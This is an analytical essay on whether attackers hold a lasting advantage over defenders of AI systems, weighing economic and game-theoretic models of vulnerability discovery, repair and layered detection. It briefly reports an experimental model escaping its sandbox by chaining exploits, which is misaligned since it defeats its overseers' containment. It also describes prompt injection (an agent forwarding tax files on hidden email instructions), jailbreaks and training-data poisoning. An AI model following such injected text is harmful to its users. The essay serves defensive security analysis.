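# Is There Real Evidence That Offense Outpaces Defense Against AI Systems?

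## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In computer security, the offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to break into a system with those needed to keep intruders out. Security professionals have long said that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Ross Anderson made an economic argument for this saying in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), and Alex Gaynor disputes it in *The worst truism in information security*. In recent years people have applied the saying to AI systems. Companies now connect AI models to inboxes, browsers and files, so a lasting advantage for attackers would limit what anyone could safely let these models handle.

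*Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, turns the saying into a model of breach probability: a breach happens if any one path into the system works, so the defender has to account for every path and the attacker for only one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its developer has forbidden), draws the same contrast for language models and warns that they may stay "persistently vulnerable" if attack research keeps outpacing defenses. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025), David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group was blunter about applications with AI built in: "Defenders are so far on the back foot, they've already fallen over."

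*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) repeats a calculation that Sven Krasser, chief scientist at the security firm CrowdStrike, made in support of the saying. If a detector catches 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who tries 500 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent, of getting through at least once. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that attempts take no resources, are independent of one another and have no consequences. A defender who keeps catching break-ins from the same account would normally close it long before the 500th. And a detector that caught 99.99 percent of attacks would cut the same attacker's chance to about 5 percent. The saying doesn't account for the resources each attempt takes or how much better the detector can get, both of which are questions of fact.

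### What attackers do to AI systems

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a related term, *zero day attack*, more narrowly, covering only previously unknown flaws. These terms come from ordinary software and fit AI models a little loosely, because a flaw in a model is seldom a specific line of code.

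*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues attacks on AI systems for NIST. One is the jailbreak, in which the user gets a chatbot to answer a forbidden request, such as how to make an illegal drug. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a subject area, so an attacker who has found one can keep using it.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a code editor. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to summarize unread email, one of the messages contains hidden instructions, and the agent forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger.

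Tampering changes the model itself. An attacker might plant documents on the web that a developer later collects as training data, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. An attacker might also alter the model's parameters, or weights. This is easy to attempt with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

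Arguments about AI and security often mix up attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building more powerful AI, repeats the saying almost word for word in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, but it is discussing people who use language models to find flaws in other software. Either attackers or defenders could gain the advantage there without the language models themselves becoming any easier to attack. The two subjects overlap when AI changes how hard it is to find or fix flaws in AI, as when OpenAI trained a model to hunt for prompt injections that work on its own browser agent. They also overlap when a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware, though only the jailbreak is an attack on an AI system.

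Agents can also do harm with no attacker involved. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, mentions a developer's disclosure that an experimental model had chained exploits to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such cases are worrying, but they have no attacker whose costs could be compared with the defender's. Vassilev and colleagues also leave failures without an adversary out of their catalogue.

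### Whether anyone can fix the flaws

The view that AI is harder to repair than other software predates today's chatbots. Hoffman, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that flaws in the machine learning systems states might use to guard their networks "cannot simply be patched". A developer can fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the code, but a trained model has no faulty line to correct. The developer instead retrains it on examples of the attack, which can make it more vulnerable to a different attack. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. Hoffman wrote that "the attackers appear to be winning" their race against the people who protect such systems.

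Hoffman also wrote that it was too early for definitive conclusions, and some of the material in the paper favors defenders. An attacker who can neither inspect a model nor probe it repeatedly has to guess at its weaknesses. The company Cylance also announced a fix shortly after hearing of a flaw in its antivirus software, which was based on machine learning. Researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber had found a trick that made the software pass 84 percent of 384 malicious files as harmless. It is unclear whether the fix blocked only that trick or a whole family of them.

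Prompt injection has since become the usual example of an AI flaw that cannot be fully fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and user input to the database separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The post advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that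 happens. For instance, a model should not have access to powerful tools while it reads mail from strangers.

Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was selling the browser agent. But the company was fairly optimistic about making attacks harder to carry out. Unlike outsiders, it can see its own model's reasoning, and it can use a lot of computing power to look for attacks before anyone else finds them. It had already used attacks found by its automated attacker to train a more resistant version of the agent and released it to users.

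In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the security nonprofit OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The following day, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, who led the writing of its catalogue of attacks. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems and shows that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. It doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that gets past a given set, or estimate what the search would cost. Vassilev's practical aim is to keep finding and repairing weaknesses until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

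Open-weight models are harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor them, and developers cannot force a fix onto copies that people have already downloaded.

### Four versions of the claim

Vassilev and OpenAI both expect that some attacks will always get through, and both think that defenders can still make attacking expensive. Someone who goes by the saying alone would find that combination odd. It stops being odd once the claim that attackers have the advantage is split into four:

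1. Someone can break every AI system.
2. Breaking costs less than defending. More exactly, a given rise in security costs the defender more than it costs the attacker to cancel it. This is attacker advantage in the strict sense.
3. The gap widens as both sides spend more. If attackers and defenders increase their budgets in the same proportion, attackers succeed more often than before.
4. Actual losses from attacks on AI systems grow, and grow faster than the use of those systems.

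Much of the evidence people cite supports version 1, and it is strong. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. But version 1 can be true almost regardless of how hard the jailbreaks are to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers succeeded both times, so version 1 remained true even though the work took about forty times as long. The cost of finding a jailbreak also varies between models at any given time. With its own attack tools, FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000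 to find one, if one exists.

These figures do not settle version 2 either, because they cover only the attacker's effort. Davies credits the improvement to effort and investment, not to smarter models. If a developer spent millions of dollars to make an attack take seven hours longer, version 2 would still hold.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) address the costs of both attack and defense in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They write that some evidence suggests getting around safeguards (any measures meant to stop misuse or hijacking of a model) is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Their main example is that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant unwanted behavior in a model. That number is strikingly small, but it reflects only the attacker's side, with no cost given for the defense, and one measurement cannot show that anything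 is getting cheaper. Their other example is that models fine-tuned by developers for one harmful purpose then misbehave in unrelated ways, which is alarming but has little to do with relative cost.

Version 2 can hold when version 3 fails. Version 2 requires the price of the cheapest working attack to rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar the defender spends. Version 3 requires that price to rise by a smaller percentage than the defender's spending. Suppose a developer doubles its spending on safeguards from $1 million to $2 million, and the price of the cheapest working attack rises from $5,000 to $20,000. Version 2 holds because an attacker can cancel the effect of the developer's extra $1 million with an extra $15,000. Version 3 fails because the price of the attack quadrupled while the developer's spending doubled. An attacker whose budget also doubled, from $5,000 to $10,000,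 could afford the attack before and now cannot.

Even where version 2 holds, the defender may do well enough. A developer can tolerate a bad exchange rate if thousands of attackers each have to pay the $20,000 and none of them would gain that much. The same exchange rate is much worse for the developer if one attacker pays and then posts the jailbreak for everyone.

As for what would count as evidence, every new break supports version 1, and a system that stayed unbroken through years of well-funded attempts would count against it. Vassilev's proof makes such a system an unlikely find, at least where the defense is a fixed set of guardrails. (Getting past the guardrails of a model with no access to anything valuable, and no dangerous knowledge, would be a rather empty win.)

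Testing version 2 requires knowing how much a developer spent on a particular improvement and how much attackers then had to spend to regain their old success rate. If the attackers spent less, that supports version 2. A cheap fix that prevents a whole class of exploits, as separating commands from input did for databases, would be strong evidence against it.

Testing version 3 requires making the same comparison at several levels of spending. The attack success rate is the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed within ten attempts. If it rose as both sides spent more, that would support version 3. Bengio and colleagues found that the rate fell slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but was still around half. This is weak evidence against version 3 because the numbers came from the developers and do not include what either side spent.

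Testing version 4 requires a count of money stolen, data leaked and people harmed, divided by some measure of use, because losses from any popular technology tend to grow as more people take it up. Rising losses per user would support version 4, and a flat or falling rate would count against it. The counts are hard to interpret, though. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's 2026 list of risks in language model applications, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not yet bothered to try injection, or if victims had failed to notice it. And if OWASP is right,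 losses are low because defenders spend money to keep them low, and that spending falls under version 2.

The result of a test also depends on when losses are measured. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, then a decade of compromises and leaks pushed developers toward better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Version 4 would have appeared true to someone measuring losses before the peak, but false to someone measuring them today. David C doesn't expect prompt injection to be fixed as cleanly. Even so, a few years of rising losses would look much the same whether attackers had gained a permanent advantage or losses were approaching a similar peak.

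## Theoretical arguments for and against an attacker advantage

An attacker needs only one way in, but may have to search a long time to find it. Anderson's 2001 paper made an argument about how long that search takes, and later theory is easiest to understand as a series of changes to his assumptions. He wrote about ordinary software, but his arithmetic applies to any system with many hidden flaws and two parties looking for them.

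### Anderson's million bugs

Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs. Finding any particular bug takes an average of a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, and can test the product for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

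With a million bugs in the software, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, the attacker, finds one a year. Brian, the defender, has to find that same bug. He finds some 10,000 bugs over the year, but the chance that Paddy's is among them is only about 1 percent (1 − exp(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000)).

The paper instead reports that Brian finds 100,000 bugs, with a 10 percent chance that Paddy's is one of them. Those figures would require 100,000,000 hours a year, ten times Brian's stated budget. The error favors the defender, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's argument. His conclusion holds even with the larger budget, because after ten years Brian would have found only about 63 percent of all the bugs, and the chance that he had found all ten of Paddy's would be about 1 percent.

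The example also implies an attacker advantage, in the strict sense, of about a million to one. Brian's ten million hours of work in a year reduce the expected number of bugs that only Paddy has found by 1 percent, and Paddy can make up the difference with about 10 more hours of testing.

This result assumes that all the bugs are equally hard to find, that the two men search at random and independently of each other, and that each repair closes exactly one bug. It also assumes that Paddy needs only one bug to succeed and that Brian gets everything he finds repaired. Anderson doubts the last of these, joking that Microsoft would have started filtering out Brian's reports.

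Anderson considers three things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs are critical to security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or people to trade findings with, to find one critical bug a year, but their 100,000 hours of work would still be only a hundredth of Brian's. Second, one fix might remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical ones are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them. Third, the designers could keep the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson didn't expect this to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and platform vendors need to attract developers.

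The NCSC's advice to keep powerful tools away from a model while it reads email from strangers closely resembles the last of these, because it also shrinks the part of the system that has to be flawless. Companies that sell AI agents have much the same reason to resist as Anderson's vendors did, since customers pay for agents that can carry out tasks.

Anderson thought incentives made the imbalance worse. A US intelligence agency that discovers a new exploit can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. So some of the people best able to help defenders may be working for attackers.

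### How much one repair can close

Whether one fix removes many flaws matters a good deal for AI. A developer who hears of a jailbreak can retrain the model or add a filter, and the result may block a single wording or a whole family of attacks. Anderson gave no formula for this, but his numbers can illustrate it. Suppose Brian makes the year's 10,000 or so repairs in one batch, and each repair also closes 100 other bugs, picked at random from the million. Together the repairs make about a million random closures, some of which hit the same bug more than once. The chance that none of them closes a given bug is about exp(−1), or 37 percent. Brian therefore has about a 63 percent chance of closing Paddy's bug, up from 1 percent, with no extra testing.

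The same calculation for other values of repair breadth, again purely as an illustration, gives these results:

| Other bugs closed by each repair | Chance that Brian closes Paddy's bug within a year | Hours Paddy needs to expect one bug that Brian has not closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,010 |
| 10 | 10% | 1,120 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,730 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 146,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 21,000,000 |

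Broad repairs help Brian less than the middle column might suggest. If each repair also closes 100 other bugs, he probably closes the one Paddy found, but Paddy can restore his old position with about 1,700 more hours, compared with Brian's 10,000,000. The attacker keeps the advantage, in the strict sense, until each repair closes more than about 900 other bugs, after which the hours Paddy needs rise very steeply.

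Picking the extra bugs at random also favors Brian, because real repairs tend to close bugs similar to the one he found, and Paddy can look elsewhere. How many other flaws a repair to an AI model closes has to be measured.

### Sparse or dense

The number of flaws matters too. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, raised the question while discussing whether the US government should stockpile vulnerabilities or disclose them so that vendors could fix them. He wrote that if vulnerabilities are sparse, then "every vulnerability we find and fix improves security", even one that the Chinese government already knows about (quoted in Goldsmith, 2014, *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities*).

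Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, argued that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them all. The plan relies on rediscovery, since anyone who refused to sell would risk someone else finding the same flaw and selling it to the government first. Rediscovery is very unlikely in Anderson's example, and researchers have since tried to measure how often it happens in real software. Geer added that machine-written code might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

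*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), however, argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position. It argues that vulnerabilities are sparse in intensively searched projects, such as OpenSSL and the Chrome browser, and that fixing them there improves security. But it adds that the world contains an enormous amount of other code, which changes quickly, so new vulnerabilities keep arriving.

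All of these answers could be right. A program might always contain one more vulnerability while each one takes ten times as long to find as the last. The budget an attacker needs depends on vulnerability density, the number of findable vulnerabilities in a system relative to the effort spent searching. In Anderson's example, Brian's chance of finding Paddy's particular bug depends only on Brian's hours, but the number of bugs affects how long Paddy has to search to find one. If the product held 100 bugs instead of a million, each just as hard to find, Paddy would need 10,000,000 hours to expect to find one, as many as Brian has.

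Geer (2019) later returned to the question with a rough figure from the security firm Veracode, which finds about 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of 35 million lines, the size Anderson gives for Windows 2000, would have 3,500 vulnerabilities, about a third of the 10,000 critical bugs in Anderson's example. Geer also repeats Dave Aitel's argument that the scarce resource is people who can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, rather than vulnerabilities themselves. This is less reassuring for AI models, because a jailbreak input that reveals a flaw already exploits it.

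The density of flaws is also hard to define for a language model, because it depends on what counts as one flaw. Flaws are about as dense as they could be if every wording of an attack counts separately, but there may be far fewer if we count only underlying weaknesses, each of which one broad repair could remove. So anyone who claims that AI flaws are dense is partly claiming that each repair blocks only a narrow range of attacks.

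### When both sides spend more

Anderson kept both budgets fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both grow, which is the third version of the claim about attackers. In their model a system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are measured by how many vulnerabilities each would turn up. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

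min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero-days is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 10 vulnerabilities, both sides have equal budgets, and each unit of budget finds one vulnerability. The attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side spends one unit. This number peaks at 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten. More spending by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two light searches rarely find the same vulnerabilities, but later helps the defender, who has by then found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

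In the same model, one version of the claim can hold while another fails. Suppose the attacker wants to spend just enough to expect one zero-day. That takes 2 units when the defender spends 5, and 2.5 when the defender spends 6. The attacker's spending has risen by 25 percent and the defender's by only 20, so the gap is no longer widening in the attacker's favor. But the attacker still has the advantage in the strict sense, because half a unit of attack canceled a whole unit of defense. That advantage is gone by the time the defender goes from 8 units to 9, when the attacker has to go from 5 to 10.

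Garfinkel and Dafoe don't really contradict Anderson. Brian has found 1 percent of the bugs, which puts him at the start of the curve, where more spending on both sides helps the attacker. They dispute only that he has to stay at that stage.

Reaching the turning point may take a great deal of effort, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. In Anderson's version, the testers keep running into bugs they have already seen, and Brian would need 2.3 billion hours to find 90 percent of them and 4.6 billion to find 99 percent. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered such diminishing returns and found that the basic pattern remains, but the turning point could require more effort than anyone can manage.

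They also assume that no new vulnerabilities appear in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. The first assumption is clearly false over any long period, because developers keep releasing new software and models. In practice, the defender has to find flaws faster than developers add them. Dropping the second assumption helps the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human testers do. If so, automation would favor defenders even before they had found most of the flaws.

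*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result matters only if companies invest in defense, because any investment by an attacker beats no investment by the defender.

The pattern also does not appear in every kind of conflict. It requires that the defender can cover every possible point of attack and that full cover at a point stops any attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defense probably fails the first condition. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and a ship fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, however many are fired, so doubling both sides' missiles doubles the damage.

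An AI safeguard could behave either way. If a filter lets through a fixed share of attacks no matter how much its developer spends, it works like the interceptors, and more traffic means more successful attacks. It works more like the search for zero-days if the developer improves it after each successful attack, at least if the improvements last.

### Waiting to see where the attack comes

In both of these models, the defender tries to find flaws before anyone uses them. Game theorists have also modeled the saying more directly. In a game by Clark and Konrad, which Fultz (2009) describes, the defender has to protect every one of several nodes, while the attacker needs to compromise just one. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, repeat this kind of game over many rounds. In each round, the attacker picks the cheapest attack the defender has not yet blocked and carries it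 out if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack and wait for the next.

The defender knows what each defense costs but is unsure which attacks are cheap. In the worked example, it protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible threats and loses $25,000 to each successful attack. With no uncertainty, it buys 11 defenses at the start and suffers no attacks. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that must choose all its defenses at the start buys 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4 percent of rounds. A defender that can add more later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds, but earns a higher return on its security spending, 52.8 percent instead of 31.2 percent.

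With still more uncertainty, the defender who can choose only once buys no defenses and suffers an attack in every round. The defender who can respond buys 7 defenses and suffers attacks in 15.7 percent of rounds.

Breaches are harder to use as evidence of an attacker advantage because a company that suffers more attacks than its neighbor may be spending its money better. Böhme and Moore give a real example from payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, and criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. The banks had foreseen the fall but not how quickly the criminals would move. The banks then started to defend some of the new targets, such as online payments.

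Waiting works only if the defender can withstand the attacks that reveal the weak points. Böhme and Moore assume that each attack causes a fixed, fairly small loss and that a countermeasure works reliably once the defender buys it. They acknowledge that they leave out losses to other people. An AI developer who waits to see which jailbreaks criminals use may be making a choice that is sensible for itself but harms its users, and no one would want to discover a jailbreak only after it had helped someone make a biological weapon.

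A defender can also pay to reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to secure software engineering, which it treats as a way to learn about vulnerabilities before release while raising the attacker's costs. For an AI developer, the natural equivalent is to hire people to attack an AI system before launch.

### Layers and detection

In Anderson's example, the attacker, Paddy, wins as soon as he finds a bug that the defender, Brian, has not found. Gaynor objects that finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a successful attack. Sandboxing software can force an attacker to find and combine several vulnerabilities. Storing passwords in scrambled form makes a stolen database less valuable. Monitoring gives the defender a chance to stop an attack in progress, so the attacker has to be perfect, since one noisy mistake may lose everything gained so far. Gaynor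 considers defenders to be winning as long as finding a vulnerability and exploiting it undetected costs more than the assets are worth.

Suppose an attack has five stages, and the attacker has an even chance of getting through each one unnoticed. If the stages are independent, the whole attack has about a 3 percent chance (0.5^5) of succeeding.

This calculation fails when the stages' failures are correlated. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that beats all five stages at once, such as a stolen administrator's password. The average success rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.031, or about 13 percent, and adding more stages that the same password opens will never bring it below 10 percent. AI safeguards seem quite exposed to this problem. A developer might use one language model to screen the inputs of another, and if the two were trained on similar data, wording that gets past one may well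 get past the other. Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to get around their mitigations, and recommends testing the mitigations by attacking them.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines how layers hold up when AI allows a huge number of attempts. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one break-in is

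1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Krasser's calculation, 500 attempts against a detector that catches 99 percent, covers only a single layer of defense. A second, independent detector of the same quality cuts the attacker's chance from 99.3 percent to about 5 percent, and a third cuts it to about 0.05 percent. Each added layer multiplies the chance that a single attempt succeeds by that layer's failure rate, while more attempts raise the overall chance at most proportionally. Even poor layers work if there are enough of them. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance of a break-in at about 1 in 1,000 against five attempts. By the same formula, 27 such layers would give at least as much protection against five million attempts.

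All this assumes that each layer and each attempt fails independently of the others. Lohn notes that the attempts in today's mass attacks usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they repeat one technique. AI could make the attempts more varied and so closer to independent, as Krasser assumes.

AI attackers might also learn from their failures. Lohn models this by assuming that once an attacker beats a layer, it stays beaten for that attacker. The number of attempts needed then grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and without detection every attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through. With detection, the defense can still hold. For example, if there are 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being caught, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is less than 5 percent.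 Doubling the detection rate, the number of layers or the attempts needed per layer reduces that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

This works only if the defender removes each attacker it catches and repairs every layer that attacker got past. That is fairly easy with a stolen password but much less certain with a jailbreak, and someone who loses one chatbot account may be able to open another in a few minutes.

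### Eighteen arguments

In a separate review of the literature, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for an offensive one:

| For the defense | For the offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can make systems resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
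| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can supply their own computing resources | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through all the defenses | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders need their systems to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk escalation | Defenders have systematic vulnerabilities |
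| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders have systemic vulnerabilities |

The old saying and Gaynor's reply both appear on the list, and Lohn explains how both can be true. An attacker has to get past every defense within a campaign, but needs only one campaign to succeed. Failed campaigns do the attacker little harm unless they reveal techniques or infrastructure to the defender.

One of Lohn's examples is close to Anderson's. A superior defensive AI agent identifies and blocks a million likely attack methods, while an inferior offensive agent finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Suppose each of the attacker's methods independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being on the defender's list. The chance that at least one is missing is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Lohn also gives the opposite case, in which the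 better agent finds everything the weaker one finds and more, so the attacker needs an agent as good as the defender's. The two cases differ only in how much the agents' discoveries overlap, the same correlation that helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

Several of the defender's advantages also apply when a developer runs an AI model on its own servers. The developer sees every query, decides what the model can reach, and can devote as much computing power to monitoring as it can afford. Lohn points out that an attacker inside someone else's network often can't use large amounts of computing power, because moving large amounts of data in or out may reveal the attack. Most of these advantages disappear with an open-weight model, because an attacker can experiment on their own copy without being observed.

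The need for reliability also puts AI developers at a disadvantage. Lohn's example is the 2024 CrowdStrike update that grounded airlines. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a safeguard that blocks harmless requests, which paying customers are likely to notice quickly.

Lohn does not combine the arguments into an overall verdict, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals for one balance to cover them all and published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of up to a million. CSET is somewhat more hopeful about defense in its summary of the review. It says defenders might gain more from AI than attackers do, because they can impose delays and other friction on attackers, but calls this "far from guaranteed".

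### What fast repair is worth

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) deals with AI systems specifically. It starts from Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails stops every attack, and considers a developer who keeps updating the guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer eventually blocks every attack in a finite set if testing always has some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them.

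Blocking every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks many attacks at once. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tries one at random. If each repair blocks a single attack, the paper's formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to block them all. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds.

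The result is weaker if the set of attacks keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer conversations or gain new tools. The defender still blocks each attack eventually, but at any given moment some attack may remain open, and a persistent attacker can search for it. Even if the set of attacks is finite, the result holds only if updates never undo earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan note that this condition needs separate proof, because further training can weaken a model's existing safeguards.

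They then turn to money, using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. The defender chooses how fast to find flaws before an attack (a rate m) and how fast to repair them after one (a rate μ). The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into searching. A successful attack pays the attacker for as long as the flaw stays open, and costs the defender for just as long. The attacker gives up altogether when

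m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is what a unit of search costs. Since the two rates are multiplied together, doubling the speed of repair deters an attacker exactly as well as doubling the speed of discovery.

When a defender cannot afford to deter an attacker, repairing flaws faster can be a better investment than finding more of them. At the starting point of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, a small increase in the rate of repair reduces expected losses three times as much as an equal increase in the rate of discovery. In one case with cheap attacks, a defender who can invest in both suffers a break 58 percent of the time, the same as a defender who can invest only in discovery. But the first defender's flaws stay open for less than half as long on average (0.25 units of time per opportunity,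 against 0.58). When attacks are cheaper still, the best plan puts all the additional money into repair. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data on real attacks, so the example shows that fast repair can be worth more than finding more flaws, but not how often this is the case.

Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. If finding and repairing flaws is expensive compared with the losses this prevents, the defender minimizes its total costs by tolerating some attacks. An attacker can therefore keep succeeding even when the defender has chosen the best budget, much as in Böhme and Moore's game.

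The case for fast repair depends heavily on the assumption that harm accumulates for as long as a flaw stays open. That assumption fits a jailbreak that thousands of people use until the developer blocks it, but fits poorly when one successful attack does most of the damage. If an agent has already sent someone's tax documents to a stranger, repairing the flaw within the hour only protects other people from the same attack.

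## How long software vulnerabilities last and who finds them

Anderson gave his defender a 1 percent chance of finding the attacker's bug within a year, but he calculated that figure from an invented total of a million bugs. Since 2004, researchers have tried to measure how long flaws in real software stay hidden, whether searching makes them scarcer, how often two people find the same one, and how fast attackers and users react once a flaw is public. Nearly all of this work depends on flaws that somebody eventually reported, and the records rarely include how many hours people spent searching. A drop in reports can therefore mean that a program has fewer flaws left or that fewer people are searching it.

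### From mistake to attack

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, described the life of a vulnerability in roughly these steps:

1. A developer releases software that contains the flaw.
2. Someone finds it.
3. If the finder is an attacker, a small group may exploit the flaw in private.
4. Someone publishes a description, usually on the day the vendor releases a patch.
5. Users install the patch, some within hours and some never.
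6. Other attackers learn of the flaw from the description or the patch, and exploit machines that still lack the fix.

The order can vary, and attacks can begin at any point after the second step. If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first, the private attacks in the third step never happen. Publication sets off the public attacks in the sixth step no matter who found the flaw first.

This makes it less obvious than it sounds that finding flaws does any good. Suppose the researcher can either publish or keep quiet. Publishing leads to a wave of attacks on people who have not yet installed the patch, at a cost Rescorla calls C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless somebody else finds the flaw. If an attacker does, the public first suffers the private attacks, at a cost of C_priv, and then the same public wave once the secret is out. If p is the probability of rediscovery, publishing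 reduces the expected cost only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if private attacks would do half as much damage as the public wave of attacks, publishing reduces expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery is above two-thirds. Rescorla deliberately assumed that every rediscoverer is an attacker, an assumption that favors publishing.

### Whether searching uses up the flaws

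Rescorla then tried to estimate p from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. Rescorla dated 1,391 flaws in popular programs by the release of the earliest affected version. If searching uses up the flaws in a release, discoveries should become rarer as the release ages. Rescorla found no statistically significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Grouping flaws by the year they entered the code showed a clear decline only for those from 1999.

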